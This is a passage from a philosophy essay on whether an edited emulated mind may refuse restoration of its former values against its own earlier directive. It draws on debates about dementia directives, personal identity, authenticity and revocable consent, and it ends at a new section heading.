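The signer resembles the ticket buyers in the concert study, because she was also securing a future chance to enjoy something she loved at the time. The buyers overpay because they may no longer like the band by the night of the concert. The restored mind, however, will love music, because reversion brings back the taste as well as the opportunity. The signer's plan is therefore unlikely to fail in the same way. The edited mind can fairly reply that a plan that works by changing whoever objects to it would always look successful afterwards.

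Dworkin could accept all this evidence, because on his integrity view the right to decide does not rest on good judgement. But ignorance can still matter, since doctors protect autonomy by requiring informed consent before treatment, as Bae points out. A patient who agrees to an operation can also ask questions up to the last moment and withdraw if the answers worry her. Someone who signs a strict directive gives up that protection, so it is reasonable to expect her to know more when she signs.

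Ines could get much of that knowledge from a trial. Margo could not, because nobody can have Alzheimer's disease for two weeks and then recover to write a directive about it. A clinic could give Ines the edit for two weeks, restore her, and let her decide about the full year with her memories of the trial intact. She would then know what her evenings are like without the longing, and whether she had objected to being restored. If she had objected and still signed a directive for the year, it would be hard to say that she had failed to imagine the edited mind's point of view.

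A trial would not completely remove Dresser's worry, because a signer cannot learn in two weeks what it is like to have built a year's worth of habits and plans. The clinic would also face the original dispute on a smaller scale if Ines refused to be restored when the trial ended. Still, the objection from ignorance is much weaker if the signer has tried the edit.

### How strictly people want to bind themselves

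People's concern for the shape of their whole lives is central to Dworkin's account, but Dresser doubts that this concern is as common as he supposes. Many people put less effort into a coherent life story than into adjusting to whatever happens to them, and they may have no strong wish for their last years to match the earlier ones.

The best direct evidence on how strongly people want their earlier wishes to bind them later comes from dialysis patients. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 patients whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway doctors and family should have to override that answer if doing so were in the patient's best interests. The patients disagreed sharply, with 39 percent wanting to give no leeway, 19 percent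 a little, 11 percent a lot and 31 percent complete leeway.

*Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999) reports a later survey on whom patients wanted to involve. Half had discussed end-of-life care with their families, but only 6 percent had done so with doctors. They were most comfortable with laws that would let their families decide if they became incapable. Patients can trust their families and still want them to follow instructions without exception, so the survey provides little evidence of how strictly patients wanted their instructions followed.

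In the 1992 figures, 39 percent of people gave no leeway to depart from their directives and 31 percent gave complete leeway, so it is risky to assume either that people want their directives followed exactly or that they intend them as advice. The sensible response is to ask each person. Ines's clinic did not ask how much leeway she wanted to give, although her wording suggests none. Had it asked, it might have learned what to do in version D, where she would probably have cared about the new risk.

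The survey is less informative about version A. The patients were giving other people leeway to act for their good after they lost the ability to decide. They did not say whether their own later, competent refusal should count. A patient might want doctors to follow her directive strictly because she distrusts them, and still expect to be able to change her own mind.

Dworkin can reply to Dresser on coherence that autonomy protects even people who make little use of their capacity to shape a life. A woman who takes each day as it comes can write that into her directive, or write no directive at all. This reply defends her right to decide better than it defends the claim that following an old directive is good for her. If she never cared how the parts of her life fit together, a final period that does not fit makes her life only a little worse.

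If coherence gives earlier values their authority, it also justifies too much. Franklin-Hall, drawing on Hawkins, points out that if the importance of staying true to one's earlier life justified looking back to a patient's former values, it would also justify overriding competent people who change direction. The signer's defenders face this problem directly, because the person they want to override in version A is competent.

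### The difference between valuing and wanting

Dresser's arguments so far leave open whether the edited mind's refusal has authority in its own right. Jaworska addresses that question in her 1999 article. She argues that a person's present outlook can settle what is good for her only if she can still value things, which is more than wanting them and less than having a plan for a whole life.

Someone who wants a cigarette can be happy to lose the desire, but, as Jaworska writes in a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, "we think it would be a mistake to lose our current values". A person who values something thinks she is right about it, at least for her own life. She can usually say what is good about it, and she accepts that she could be mistaken, so reasons can change her mind. Franklin-Hall explains that values in this sense also affect what a person is proud or ashamed of. They can be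 local, since a woman can value being kind to the nurse this morning without any view about how her life has gone as a whole.

This matters in dementia because a person can lose the ability to act on her values while keeping the ability to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease who has lost most of her short-term memory, is constantly confused, and cannot work out how to put her convictions into practice. Yet she still thinks it important to help others and to stay close to her family. Before her illness, she valued her independence so highly that she did not want anyone to prolong her life with Alzheimer's. She no longer has that commitment to independence, but she is still attached to her family, which gives her a strong reason to go on living.

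Jaworska uses this possibility against both of Dworkin's arguments. She replies to the argument from the patient's good that critical interests come from valuing, which does not require a sense of one's whole life. This patient therefore still has a critical interest in being with her family, and her old directive alone does not define her good. Jaworska replies to the argument from autonomy that values are the starting points of autonomous decisions and are what most needs respect. If the patient can no longer work out how to act on her values, her carers should help her and treat her, in Jaworska's words, like "any other person whose values and commitments change over time".

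A follower of Dworkin will reply that a patient who needs this much help isn't governing her own life. Her carers may have good reason to consider her attachments, but she no longer has the standing to overrule a decision she made when she could run her own affairs. Hirsch (2023) takes a middle position. She thinks some patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's are capable of "pre-forms" of autonomy, which express what is important to them and so differ from mere desires. These patients don't meet the usual requirements for autonomy, but on her view their attitudes still deserve some of the protection that autonomous choices get.

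None of this helps the signer in version A. The edited mind has views about how to live and can defend them. She thinks taking the old craving back would be a mistake, and she can consider arguments for doing so. She also governs her own life, so the Dworkinian reply to Jaworska does not apply to her. *The ability to value* proposes testing decision-making capacity by a person's ability to value instead of by whether her values are distorted or incoherent. The edited mind passes that test too, even if her friends find her new priorities strange.

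Jaworska's argument does not show that the signer's outlook was wrong or shallow. The signer also had values. She thought losing music for good would be a mistake, and she signed the directive to prevent it. Jaworska gives priority to the present outlook because she thinks that when people who can still value lose their old values, they have changed their minds in the ordinary way. Whether that description fits Ines depends on what it takes to revise a value.

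### Has the edited mind revised her values or only lost them?

Franklin-Hall accepts much of what Jaworska says about valuing but rejects the rule she draws from it. He imagines Ms. Henderson, who had always valued giving a share of her income to her church and meant to do so for the rest of her life. Because of dementia, she no longer understands that commitment. On Jaworska's rule, whether the donations matter to her good depends on whether she still values anything else. Franklin-Hall finds this odd, because her attachment to some unrelated activity seems to have no bearing on whether the donations matter.

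Jaworska later lowered her threshold from valuing to caring, which requires only a sustained emotional attachment. Franklin-Hall also points out that her view has a strange result over time. He imagines a woman, Ms. Bell, who at eighty-five has stopped minding whether her heirlooms stay in the family. On Jaworska's view, Ms. Bell's old wish about the heirlooms is irrelevant to her good while she cares about other things, but it counts again if at eighty-eight she can no longer care about anything.

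His alternative, the Revision Model, considers each value separately. Normally a person's current values count most because they are her latest revision of her earlier ones. But she has revised a value only if she is answerable for no longer holding it, which requires that she can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can't, the old value remains her last authentic judgment and still bears on her interests, alongside whatever she cares about now.

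The two views differ on Version C. The edited mind values many things, so on Jaworska's rule her present outlook alone defines her good, and the lost love of music no longer counts. On Franklin-Hall's Revision Model it still counts, because she cannot grasp that it was hers and so has not revised it. It would have to compete with the interests she has formed during the year, but the signer's case would rest on more than an old document. Franklin-Hall's view seems better here, because it is hard to see why her competence at designing experiments should cancel an attachment she cannot even consider.

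In version A, the edited mind can understand what music meant to her and think critically about it, so she seems answerable for her present view. The signer might object that she rejected that view in advance, and that this should count as much as the edited mind's later rejection of the signer's view. Franklin-Hall, who considers this symmetry in general terms, suggests that an observer might presume a person's later values to be better supported, since she has had more time to gather evidence and experience. He adds that the presumption fails when there is independent reason to think her judgement has worsened.

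That presumption fits Ines only in part. She has lived without the longing for a year, an experience the signer lacked. But the change came from the clinic, which reduced her attachment before she found reasons to prefer her new life. Franklin-Hall holds that a justified change of mind typically involves reconsidering one's reasons, and Ines did not reconsider hers during the procedure.

Revision can therefore mean two things. On a generous reading, it is enough that the edited mind can now examine the old value and reject it, whatever first weakened it. On a stricter reading, the reasons must have produced the change, so an edit alone could never count as a revision. The difference is clearest in version B, where the edited mind understands why she used to love her sister and doesn't want the feeling back. The generous reading treats this as a considered change of mind, even though an accident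 removed the feeling and she began to think about it only afterwards. Many people will find that hard to accept. The stricter reading avoids this problem, but it also casts doubt on any human value that began in an illness or a blow to the head, even if the person has thought about it carefully ever since.

Franklin-Hall asks what is good for a person and explicitly sets aside her right to rule her own life. Even if Ines's love of music survives as an interest that she has never properly revised, the clinic would still need a reason to act on it against a competent refusal. The edited mind's defenders can rely on her right to rule her own life without settling whether she revised her values. To claim that her new values have the same standing as her old ones, they must also explain how values that came from a procedure can be her own.

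## Is the edited mind still the signer, and are its new values its own?

The arguments so far have treated Ines as one person who changed. Dworkin accepted that his argument would fail if the person who signed a directive and the later patient were different people. *Dementia and personal identity* (2013) describes writers who think that dementia does make the patient a different person, and that the earlier values therefore lose their authority.

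Even if the edited mind is still Ines, her new values may not be her own, which would weaken a refusal based on them.

### Parfit's Russian nobleman

People can also use the idea of a changed self to defend an earlier wish. Derek Parfit did so in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with an example that Beck quotes at length in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989). A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and he asks her to regard any husband who has lost them as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She refuses because she believes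 that only the young man, to whom she made the promise, can release her from it.

Parfit thinks she is right. On his theory, being the same person over time means having psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of direct connections, such as remembering an experience or still holding an old intention. These connections can be strong or weak, so we can speak of earlier and later selves within one life. As Beck explains, Parfit thinks people make promises to selves, and the middle-aged man is too weakly connected to his younger self to cancel a promise made to that self.

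Ines could have done what the Russian did and stated in her directive that music is essential to her and that the clinic should treat anyone who refuses reversion as somebody else. The clinic would then owe the reversion to the signer, and the edited mind could not release the clinic from that obligation.

Beck objects that the rule that only the self who received a promise can cancel it comes with a second rule, that one self cannot commit another. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the estates are his inheritance and the young man had no right to sign them away. The problem is worse in Ines's case, because she would be signing away access to someone else's mind. Promising one person to operate on another does not give a surgeon permission to do so. If the edited mind is a different self, it cannot cancel the clinic's promise to Ines, but the clinic also has no permission to keep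 that promise.

If the edited mind is still Ines, the directive is her own, and people can usually change their own instructions. A philosopher writing on a BMJ blog thinks that because dementia typically does not break personal identity, a patient may be able to overrule her own earlier directive if she still has enough decision-making capacity. The signer therefore gains nothing by denying that the edited mind is Ines, and if she accepts that it is, she must explain why Ines may not change the directive.

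The edited mind's defenders also have reason to be careful about claiming that she is somebody new. If she is, reversion would end one person's existence to bring back another's, which is a very strong objection to it. But the original edit would then have ended the signer's life, with her agreement, so that she could get more research done, which is an absurd way to describe a woman who stopped longing for music.

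### How much of Ines survives the edit?

Beck has another objection to Parfit's example, which explains why the description seems absurd. When the Russian loses his socialism, he keeps many of his memories, character traits and projects. His wife made her promise to her husband and not only to "the socialist aspect of him", so he should still have some power to release her. Beck argues that the opposite view has a comic consequence, because marriage vows lapse when a spouse dies. If the loss of his ideals amounts to a death, the wife is now a widow and is no longer entitled to give the wife's consent that the document requires.

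Ines has changed much less than the Russian. In version A only one attachment has weakened, and only a year has passed.

Psychological connection comes in degrees, unlike numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. Some philosophers think psychological connection matters more. According to a review of Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the whole book depends on a distinction between identity and the bases of egoistic concern, which are whatever makes it rational for someone to care about a future life as her own. These bases vary mainly with psychological unity, so a person can have more reason to care about one part of her future than another, even though she will be the same individual in both.

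We can test how strong these connections are for Ines by imagining the evening before her edit. The clinic warns her that the edited mind will have bad headaches for most of March. Ines would reasonably dread those headaches, and it would be odd to tell her not to worry because by March she will care less about music. A woman facing advanced dementia may be less sure how to regard the patient she will become, who will remember little of her life and share few of her plans. On McMahan's view her uncertainty makes sense, because fewer connections hold between her and that patient.

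McMahan also discusses the directive of a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work and, like the woman in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, finds the prospect of life with dementia degrading. Ott (2009) reproduces the example in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*. McMahan sides with the woman's earlier wishes out of respect for a "reasonably full and complete life" whose parts are closely connected. Ott thinks this is inconsistent, because if weak connections to the later patient give the woman less reason to care about that patient as herself, they should also give her directive less authority.

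Ott's argument helps the signer. If a directive loses authority as the connections weaken, hers has lost almost none, so she escapes an objection that many dementia directives face. But the same strong connections make it hard to deny that the edited mind is the person who signed the directive. McMahan's reason for preferring the earlier wishes also fits Ines badly. The woman in his example has a long working life, then a much less connected final period. Ines's year after the edit is closely connected to the rest of her life, and an emulation may have far more years ahead of her than behind her, so her life before the edit is not a finished whole that the later part could spoil.

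### Would her sister still call her Ines?

If Ines's sister says that Ines is no longer the same person, she is probably reacting to a particular change rather than counting psychological connections. Psychologists have studied which changes people react to most.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The Essential Moral Self*, report five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider essential to identity, the self and the soul. Participants considered moral traits the most essential. Memory was fairly important, especially emotional memory and memory of one's own life, while perception and other low-level abilities mattered least. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) describe the basic method, in which adults imagined that another person's traits had changed. Participants thought the person would change most if moral traits such as empathy or criminality changed.

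In *the self is moral*, Levine summarises other ways the researchers asked the question. Asked what a soul would carry into a new body, people chose moral character. When asked which changes would turn someone into a new person, they ranked moral changes above total amnesia. People also said they would decline an imaginary pill that would improve their moral character because taking it would mean abandoning themselves.

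Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* points out that these situations were invented. It reports on a follow-up in which Strohminger and Nichols studied real cases of neurodegenerative disease and again found that traits such as kindness and loyalty mattered most. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, records that Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the 2014 result in 2025. Their replication also compared morality with ideology and religion.

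If these findings carry over to emulations, most people would still recognise Ines in version A, because a love of music is not a moral trait. They would be less likely to recognise her in version B, because her coldness towards her sister and two old friends is a loss of empathy and loyalty, the kind of change people treat as most damaging to identity. Her perfect memory of those relationships would do little to convince them otherwise.

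However, people in these experiments may not be judging identity at all. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* reports Starmans and Bloom's (2018) criticism that the research confuses identity with similarity. People who say a friend is "a different person" since his divorce still think he owns his house. If the sister's remark means only that Ines has become very unlike her old self, it has no bearing on who may decide about her mind, because people who have changed a great deal still make their own decisions.

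Moral approval may also influence the judgement. Heiphetz and colleagues cite experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe in which people described another person's "true self" as morally good. If the clinic's accident had instead made a cold, neglectful Ines devoted to her sister, her friends would probably say that the real Ines had finally appeared. Staff who feel sure that the real Ines loves her sister should therefore ask whether they have learned something about her or are expressing a view about how sisters should behave.

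The imaginary pill should make them more cautious still. In version B, the edited mind could refuse to have her old concern restored because, as people in the experiment said, even a moral improvement would mean giving up the self she has. Those who favour reversion in version B also have no reason to argue that she is a new person, because if she were, the signer could not have authorised anyone to change her. They would do better to accept that she is Ines and argue that the coldness isn't truly hers.

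### Carter's test for authentic preferences

A person can have desires or values that are not her own in an important sense. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, gives the example of taking a powerful hallucinogenic drug and expressing values that clash sharply with one's normal character. After the drug wore off, Carter would not want others to hold her to them.

Carter thinks authenticity should settle disputes over directives like Margo's. Carers usually weigh respect for autonomy against concern for the patient's welfare. Carter would instead have them ask only what the patient would authentically prefer, given her present settled dispositions as well as her past decisions. A directive helps answer this, but carers may overrule it if the patient has dropped the values behind it.

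Carter does not accept that authentic values must fit into a coherent life story, as she takes Dworkin to believe. At eighteen, she sang in a band and was certain that her life would be incomplete without the chance of a career in music. She later gave up this belief, partly because she came to hear how bad the band was. Her younger self would probably have been appalled, but Carter sees this as an ordinary change of character.

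Her alternative comes from John Christman, who holds that a desire or value is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. The person need not have chosen the value or actually reflected on it. Christman does require that the person be able to reflect "without constriction, pathology, or manipulation", which Margo cannot do. Carter departs from him by letting carers reflect on a patient's behalf. They should imagine Margo as she is today, with only the power of reflection added, and ask whether she would feel alienated from her contentment. Carter thinks she would be much more likely to feel alienated from the old directive.

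In version A, the staff can ask Ines for her reflections rather than imagine them. She has had a year to think about her indifference to music and feels no alienation from it. So far, Carter's test supports her refusal.

Carter makes an exception for temporary states. An alcoholic gives his partner the key to his wine cooler and tells her not to return it even if he asks. Carter thinks his later craving may be inauthentic, because there is good reason to expect him to repudiate it once it passes. She says the same of Dworkin's delirious Jehovah's Witness. Margo's case is different because no treatment can remove her dementia, so carers have no reason to consider what she would think without it.

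The signer's defenders can use this exception, because the clinic can remove Ines's edit. Without it, she would love music again and would probably think her refusal was a mistake. By that reasoning, her refusal resembles the alcoholic's craving.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because cravings and delirium usually pass by themselves and the edit does not. Carter disregards the disapproval that an imaginary, recovered Margo would feel, because it "would never come to pass" and so nothing is at stake in it. The disapproval of Ines's restored mind will never come to pass either if the clinic leaves her alone, but it will if the clinic reverts her. Carter's test therefore gives opposite results depending on what the clinic chooses, so the clinic cannot use it to make that choice.

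Ines, as edited in version A, also lacks the alcoholic's inner conflict. When he craves a drink, he usually still has his reasons for staying sober, and he may be ashamed to ask for the key. Carter allows that if the alcoholic were truly alienated from his intention to stop drinking, that intention would not yet be a settled part of his character. By the same standard, the love of music is no longer a settled part of Ines's character, though it once was.

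In version C, by contrast, the directive remains the best guide to what the edited mind would authentically prefer. Carter argues in *Still There* that people with dementia can authentically change their values because they can still feel alienated from those values or at home with them. The edited mind in version C cannot have either feeling about her love of music, because she cannot grasp that it was hers. Her refusal therefore doesn't express a settled disposition towards it.

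Carter also recommends looking at each reason behind a directive separately. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation both because she did not want to live with dementia and because she did not want doctors to hurt her with a violent procedure that was unlikely to work. She may have lost the first reason and kept the second. Likewise, besides loving music, the signer may have disliked the thought that one busy year at work would permanently decide what she cared about. If the edited mind still dislikes that thought, the staff can put it to her as a reason of her own.

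### Does it matter where the values came from?

When the staff ask whether the edited mind feels at home with her values, they are asking how her attitudes fit together now. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known theory of this structural kind. He held, roughly, that a person acts of her own free will when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, however she came to have it. An addict may pass this test if he embraces his addiction, but not if he hates it. The edited mind in version A passes easily, since she does not long for music and is glad that she doesn't.

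A structural theory has trouble with minds that other people have adjusted until nothing in them conflicts. Bradley and Saad describe Emma, whose engineers modify her until she holds her values deeply and they feel authentic to her. The engineers also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on those values. Emma can value things in Jaworska's sense, but she feels no conflict only because the engineers removed whatever conflicted with their aims.

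*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) retells a simpler example that the philosopher Alfred Mele uses to argue that history matters to autonomy. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth works less hard but is thriving in her own way. Their dean disapproves of Beth's habits and hypnotises her, which makes her psychologically like Ann in all the relevant respects. The two women's attitudes now fit together equally well, yet most people would say that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has severely damaged Beth's autonomy. The difference must lie in how each woman came to be the way she is. Bales assumes this view and acknowledges that it remains controversial.

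Beth never asked the dean to hypnotise her, which limits what her story shows about the edited mind, even though its indifference also came from a procedure. If she had asked him to make her as hard-working as Ann until she finished her thesis, her new diligence would look much more like her own. Bales suggests that the dean impairs Beth's autonomy partly because of what he does to her as one person to another, and that reason would not apply if she had requested the hypnosis. A historical theory can therefore make an exception for changes that people arrange for themselves. Without one, it would imply that the calm a man gets from taking anxiety medication is not his own.

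The history of a preference also matters in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, where the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks when people can effectively consent based on preferences formed under unjust pressure. He imagines someone whose family punished every attempt to seek their own enjoyment, and who now genuinely prefers to give things away. If this person offers a visitor an ornament, Pettigrew thinks the visitor does some wrong by taking it. He contrasts this person with Holt, who never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's demands. Through the daily attention of raising the child, Holt comes to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective. The pressure was unjust in both cases, but Holt's new preferences formed in a way that left Holt freer to judge.

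Nobody put unjust pressure on Ines, so Pettigrew's question does not quite fit her case. Still, his attention to how values form helps to separate her loss of longing from her attachment to what she now does with her evenings. The procedure removed the longing directly and gave her no room for judgement while it happened, but she came to value her evening activities by spending a year on them, much as Holt came to value parenthood. Even if the procedure tainted her indifference, that is no reason to think it tainted every value she formed afterwards. If she refuses because the old craving would crowd out a life she has come to enjoy, she is relying largely on values that formed in the ordinary way.

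This defence works less well in version B. Her coldness towards her sister also came directly from the procedure, and nobody intended it. She may have made new friends during the year, but caring about them gives her little reason to stay indifferent to the old ones. She refuses to have the concern restored mostly because of the indifference itself.

### The dilemma of a self-chosen edit

The clinic edited the signer's values on her instructions, which weakens an objection her defenders might raise, that the new values are inauthentic because a clinic produced them. If values that come from a requested procedure are not a person's own, the signer deliberately gave herself a year of values that were not hers, and she can hardly complain that the edited mind has them.

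She faces a further difficulty, because the restored mind's love of music would also come from a procedure. Her defenders can fairly reply that the love first grew over years of playing, so the clinic would be bringing back something with a good history, much as a surgeon can restore a patient's own sight. But the way the love is restored is also part of its history, and the clinic would restore it over the edited mind's explicit objection, without giving her any chance to judge it for herself. Anyone who thinks a value's history matters should care about that too.

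The signer's defenders could instead accept that choosing the edit made its results her own. That removes the difficulty about the restored love, since she requested that procedure too. But it also means that the edited mind's values belong to Ines, so its refusal is Ines's refusal. With either answer, they have not shown that the edited mind's values count for less than the signer's.

The directive's time limit may resolve the problem. Ines chose to live without her love of music for twelve months, so perhaps the new values were hers only for that period. After that, they would have no standing, and neither would a refusal based on them.

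The limit affects what the clinic may do. The signer gave it permission to alter her for a year, and if the edited mind asked for her music back, the clinic could not keep her edited on the grounds that it found her more productive. But a date in a contract doesn't seem to determine whether a value is someone's own. A smoker might have a treatment that removes her craving while she is pregnant, intending to smoke again afterwards, and then be glad to be free of cigarettes when the time comes. It would be strange to say that her wish to stay a non-smoker stopped being hers on the day she had planned to start again.

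That example may seem convincing only because most people think she is better off without cigarettes. If the treatment had removed her love of painting, many of us would feel less sure that her contentment should settle the matter. That may be because we think painting is worth more than smoking, which is a judgement about what is good for her. The date on which she had planned to stop the treatment is no more relevant in one case than in the other.

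Even so, the time limit weakens one argument for the edited mind. The signer accepted the new values only temporarily, so the edited mind cannot claim the signer's support for keeping them. After twelve months, any standing those values have must come from the edited mind's own reflection and the life she has built. In version A she has both. In version B the signer never accepted the coldness towards her sister, so the argument that Ines chose her new values fails for that change from the start. Only the edited mind's present acceptance supports the coldness.

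### Agreement that engineers can produce

A mind's present acceptance of its new values is poor support for calling them its own if somebody designed it to accept whatever values it has. Writers on artificial minds take this worry seriously because engineers could build minds that happily agree to almost anything.

Bales considers future AI systems that have moral status and are created to serve people. He supposes that they enjoy serving, never have to do anything wrong, and could leave at any time, though they never want to. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because their makers would choose their desires to suit human interests. But he suspects that a created being can be autonomous if its makers choose its goals with its own flourishing in mind and leave it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them.

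In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) borrows a more extreme example from the novelist Douglas Adams, in which a talking animal that wants to be eaten recommends parts of its own body to diners. Its eagerness does not make eating it acceptable, and for many readers makes it worse. Schwitzgebel recalls an argument from his earlier work with Mara Garza about people who choose humble jobs or sacrifice their lives for others. We respect such choices partly because they had, or should have had, a long childhood in which to explore their values and reject the ones their parents preferred. A designed person would need a similar period before its agreement meant much. In the 2025 essay, he puts this history aside and argues that a designed person must also have self-respect, including seeing itself as the equal of others.

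Ines meets these standards fairly well. She had a whole life in which to form her values before the edit, she chose the edit for her own purposes, and she is not being servile when she tells the clinic to leave her mind alone. Bales explicitly sets aside cases in which someone overwrites a mind's earlier desires, so his argument does not directly cover her. His reasons still suggest what should make the staff suspicious. Suppose her employer had proposed and paid for the edit, because researchers who don't think about music work longer hours. The edited mind might refuse reversion in the same words, but her employer would profit from a refusal it had helped to produce. The staff would then have good reason to look much harder at how the engineers had designed the edit.

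Instead of signing a directive, the signer could also have used this technique herself, by asking the engineers to give the edited mind a desire to return to her former values when the year ended. The edited mind would then have agreed to reversion, avoiding the dispute. That agreement would add very little, although seeking it looks kinder than overriding a refusal. Bradley and Saad say that if Emma consents to constant monitoring only because of earlier deception and brainwashing, her consent is morally objectionable. Ines's case would be less troubling, because nobody would have deceived her and she would have requested the change herself. But the edited mind would be agreeing because the signer had arranged for her to agree, so the clinic would still be relying on the signer's decision.

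The refusal in version A was predictable, although nobody designed it. An edit that makes Ines care less about music will usually make her care less about getting the love of music back. She might well have refused just as readily after a dull year as after a good one, so her refusal alone is weak evidence that the year went well. The staff can learn more from her reasons, especially if she can describe what she would lose. The signer's wish is just as predictable, since people who love music generally want to keep loving it.

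The staff may still doubt that her new values are fully her own, but that doubt alone does not permit them to revert her. In the Blog of the APA example, the visitor should not take the ornament, because the owner's offer rests on preferences that formed in the wrong way. That defect makes the owner's permission less effective, so the visitor's ordinary duty not to take other people's things remains. A defect in the edited mind's refusal would not give the clinic a permission it did not already have. If she lacked capacity, someone would have to decide for her, but in version A she has it, and other people may not alter a competent person's mind just because they distrust the origin of her preferences. If the clinic has permission to revert her, that permission must come from the consent the signer gave a year earlier.

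## Can earlier consent outweigh a clear-headed refusal?

Consent makes it permissible to treat people in ways that would otherwise wrong them. The signer consented freely and in writing. If consent stayed in force until somebody acted on it, then in version A the clinic could revert the edited mind no matter what she said.

In everyday cases, earlier consent does not outweigh a later refusal. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, gives the example of Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear. On the morning of the appointment, he loses his nerve and cancels. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the crucial moment and recovers it afterwards, but piercing his ear would still be wrong.

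Dougherty's principle is that, outside binding contracts, we must respect a person's well-formed present dissent even if she gave well-formed consent in the past. Present dissent is a refusal made when someone is about to act. The principle only ranks a person's refusal above her own earlier consent, so other considerations can still outweigh the refusal. For example, someone fleeing a violent mob may cross a garden even if its owner objects. Dissent is well-formed if the person is in a suitable state of mind to withdraw consent. Odysseus would not be if the Sirens had driven him mad. Dougherty also finds it plausible that a surgeon may continue when a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic cannot bear the pain and asks him to stop.

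In version C, the edited mind's refusal is probably ill-formed because she cannot understand what she is refusing. In version A, she is calm and reasons well, so her refusal looks well-formed, unless preferences produced by a procedure can't count as well-formed.

### The Subtle Sirens

The philosopher Andy Egan raised this possibility when he commented on Dougherty's paper at a conference. He imagined "Subtle Sirens", whose song changes what listeners want but leaves them calm and rational. Odysseus wants to get home to his wife and son, so he has his men tie him to the mast and asks them not to untie him. Then he hears the song, decides he would rather spend his life listening to it, and gives a clear-headed order to let him go. Nobody seems to have published a case closer to a value edit. Like Ines, Odysseus expects to change his mind and leaves instructions to ignore him when he does.

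Dougherty thinks the sailors must untie Odysseus because they are holding a rational person against his will, which is in effect kidnapping. He sees no relevant difference between Odysseus and Alfred. Most people who have given him their view disagree. In a casual show of hands, the conference audience voted 27 to 10 that the sailors may keep Odysseus tied up.

Such a vote shows very little. The 37 voters were all at one philosophy conference and could see each other's hands. The vote also didn't record their reasons. Some may have thought that Odysseus's earlier consent still counted, and others may have been thinking of his family or of how badly a life on the island would go. They also voted on whether the sailors may restrain a man, which is less drastic than changing what he wants.

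Because of this disagreement, Dougherty leaves open exactly what counts as well-formed dissent. If preferences with an "alien cause", as he calls the song, do not count, his principle may not cover the edited mind's refusal. To use the principle in version A, Ines also has to accept his verdict on the Subtle Sirens, which he supports mainly with an intuition. She can add that, unlike Odysseus, she ordered the change herself and has had a year to build a life around it.

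Dougherty describes the change in Odysseus as temporary, but the philosopher Angela Sun, in a note to *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (2025), describes it as permanent. If the change is temporary, the sailors only have to keep Odysseus tied up until it passes, and his old priorities will return without anyone interfering with his mind. If it is permanent, they will bring home a man who spends the rest of his life wishing he were back on the island. To give the earlier Odysseus what he wanted, they would have to find a second song that changes him back.

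Ines is like the permanently changed Odysseus, because her edit will not wear off and the clinic would have to reverse it, as the second song would for him. On Dougherty's reasoning this makes no difference, since a rational person's present will decides the matter either way, but it could matter a lot to those who disagree with him. Some of the 27 may have voted as they did because they expected Odysseus to recover by himself, so even they might not let the clinic revert Ines.

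### Why should the latest answer count?

Dougherty argues that objecting to the piercing as a violation of Alfred's autonomy assumes what the objection is meant to explain. The friend would be acting on a decision that Alfred had made about his own ear. People are still autonomous when they carry out an old plan or keep an old promise, so being ruled by one's past self is as much self-rule as being ruled by one's present self. This argument also weakens the defence that Dworkin's theory seemed to offer for Ines's refusal. If the edited mind complains that the clinic is taking control of her life, the clinic can answer that it is following Ines's own decision about how her life should go.

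According to another explanation, each stage of a life has its own moral standing, so last week's Alfred can no more consent for today's Alfred than a stranger could. Dougherty objects that it seems permissible to give a woman a fashionable tattoo that she will enjoy for years and then regret, although her later self never agreed to it. Dougherty also objects that if earlier stages could not commit later ones, promises would not bind the people who made them. The explanation would not help the edited mind much, because it would also imply that the original edit was wrong, since the signer chose it and the edited mind had to live with it.

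Dougherty points out that even if Alfred had explicitly consented without conditions, his friend would still have to respect his refusal. The refusal therefore matters for more than the reason that people usually consent on the understanding that they may change their minds. On this view, the signer's phrase "whatever I then say" does not give the clinic a permission that remains valid once the edited mind objects.

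In his own explanation, Dougherty compares a rule that lets present dissent defeat earlier consent with one that stops people from taking back consent once they have given it. He thinks the first rule serves people's interests better, but he admits that explaining why it binds us also requires a broader moral theory that tells us to follow useful rules.

The ability to revoke consent is useful partly because it lets people change their minds as they learn more and as their values improve, which they often do with experience. A rule that made consent irrevocable would help someone who wants an operation but loses their nerve on the day, but Dougherty thinks such cases cause few problems in practice. He worries more about people who give unconditional consent too readily. In his example, Antonio is deeply in love and tells his boyfriend that he may enter Antonio's home whenever he likes. They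 later become bitter enemies, and Antonio badly needs to be able to withdraw the permission.

Dougherty considers this advantage real but perhaps not decisive, and puts more weight on how easily others can follow the rule. Someone about to touch another person can ask whether he agrees now, but she has to rely on memory for what he agreed to last month, and she may sincerely misremember a conditional yes as an unconditional one. Under the second rule, a man accused of rape could say he reasonably believed that the woman had once consented without conditions, and courts would find it harder to convict the guilty.

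### Would the same rule suit minds that engineers can edit?

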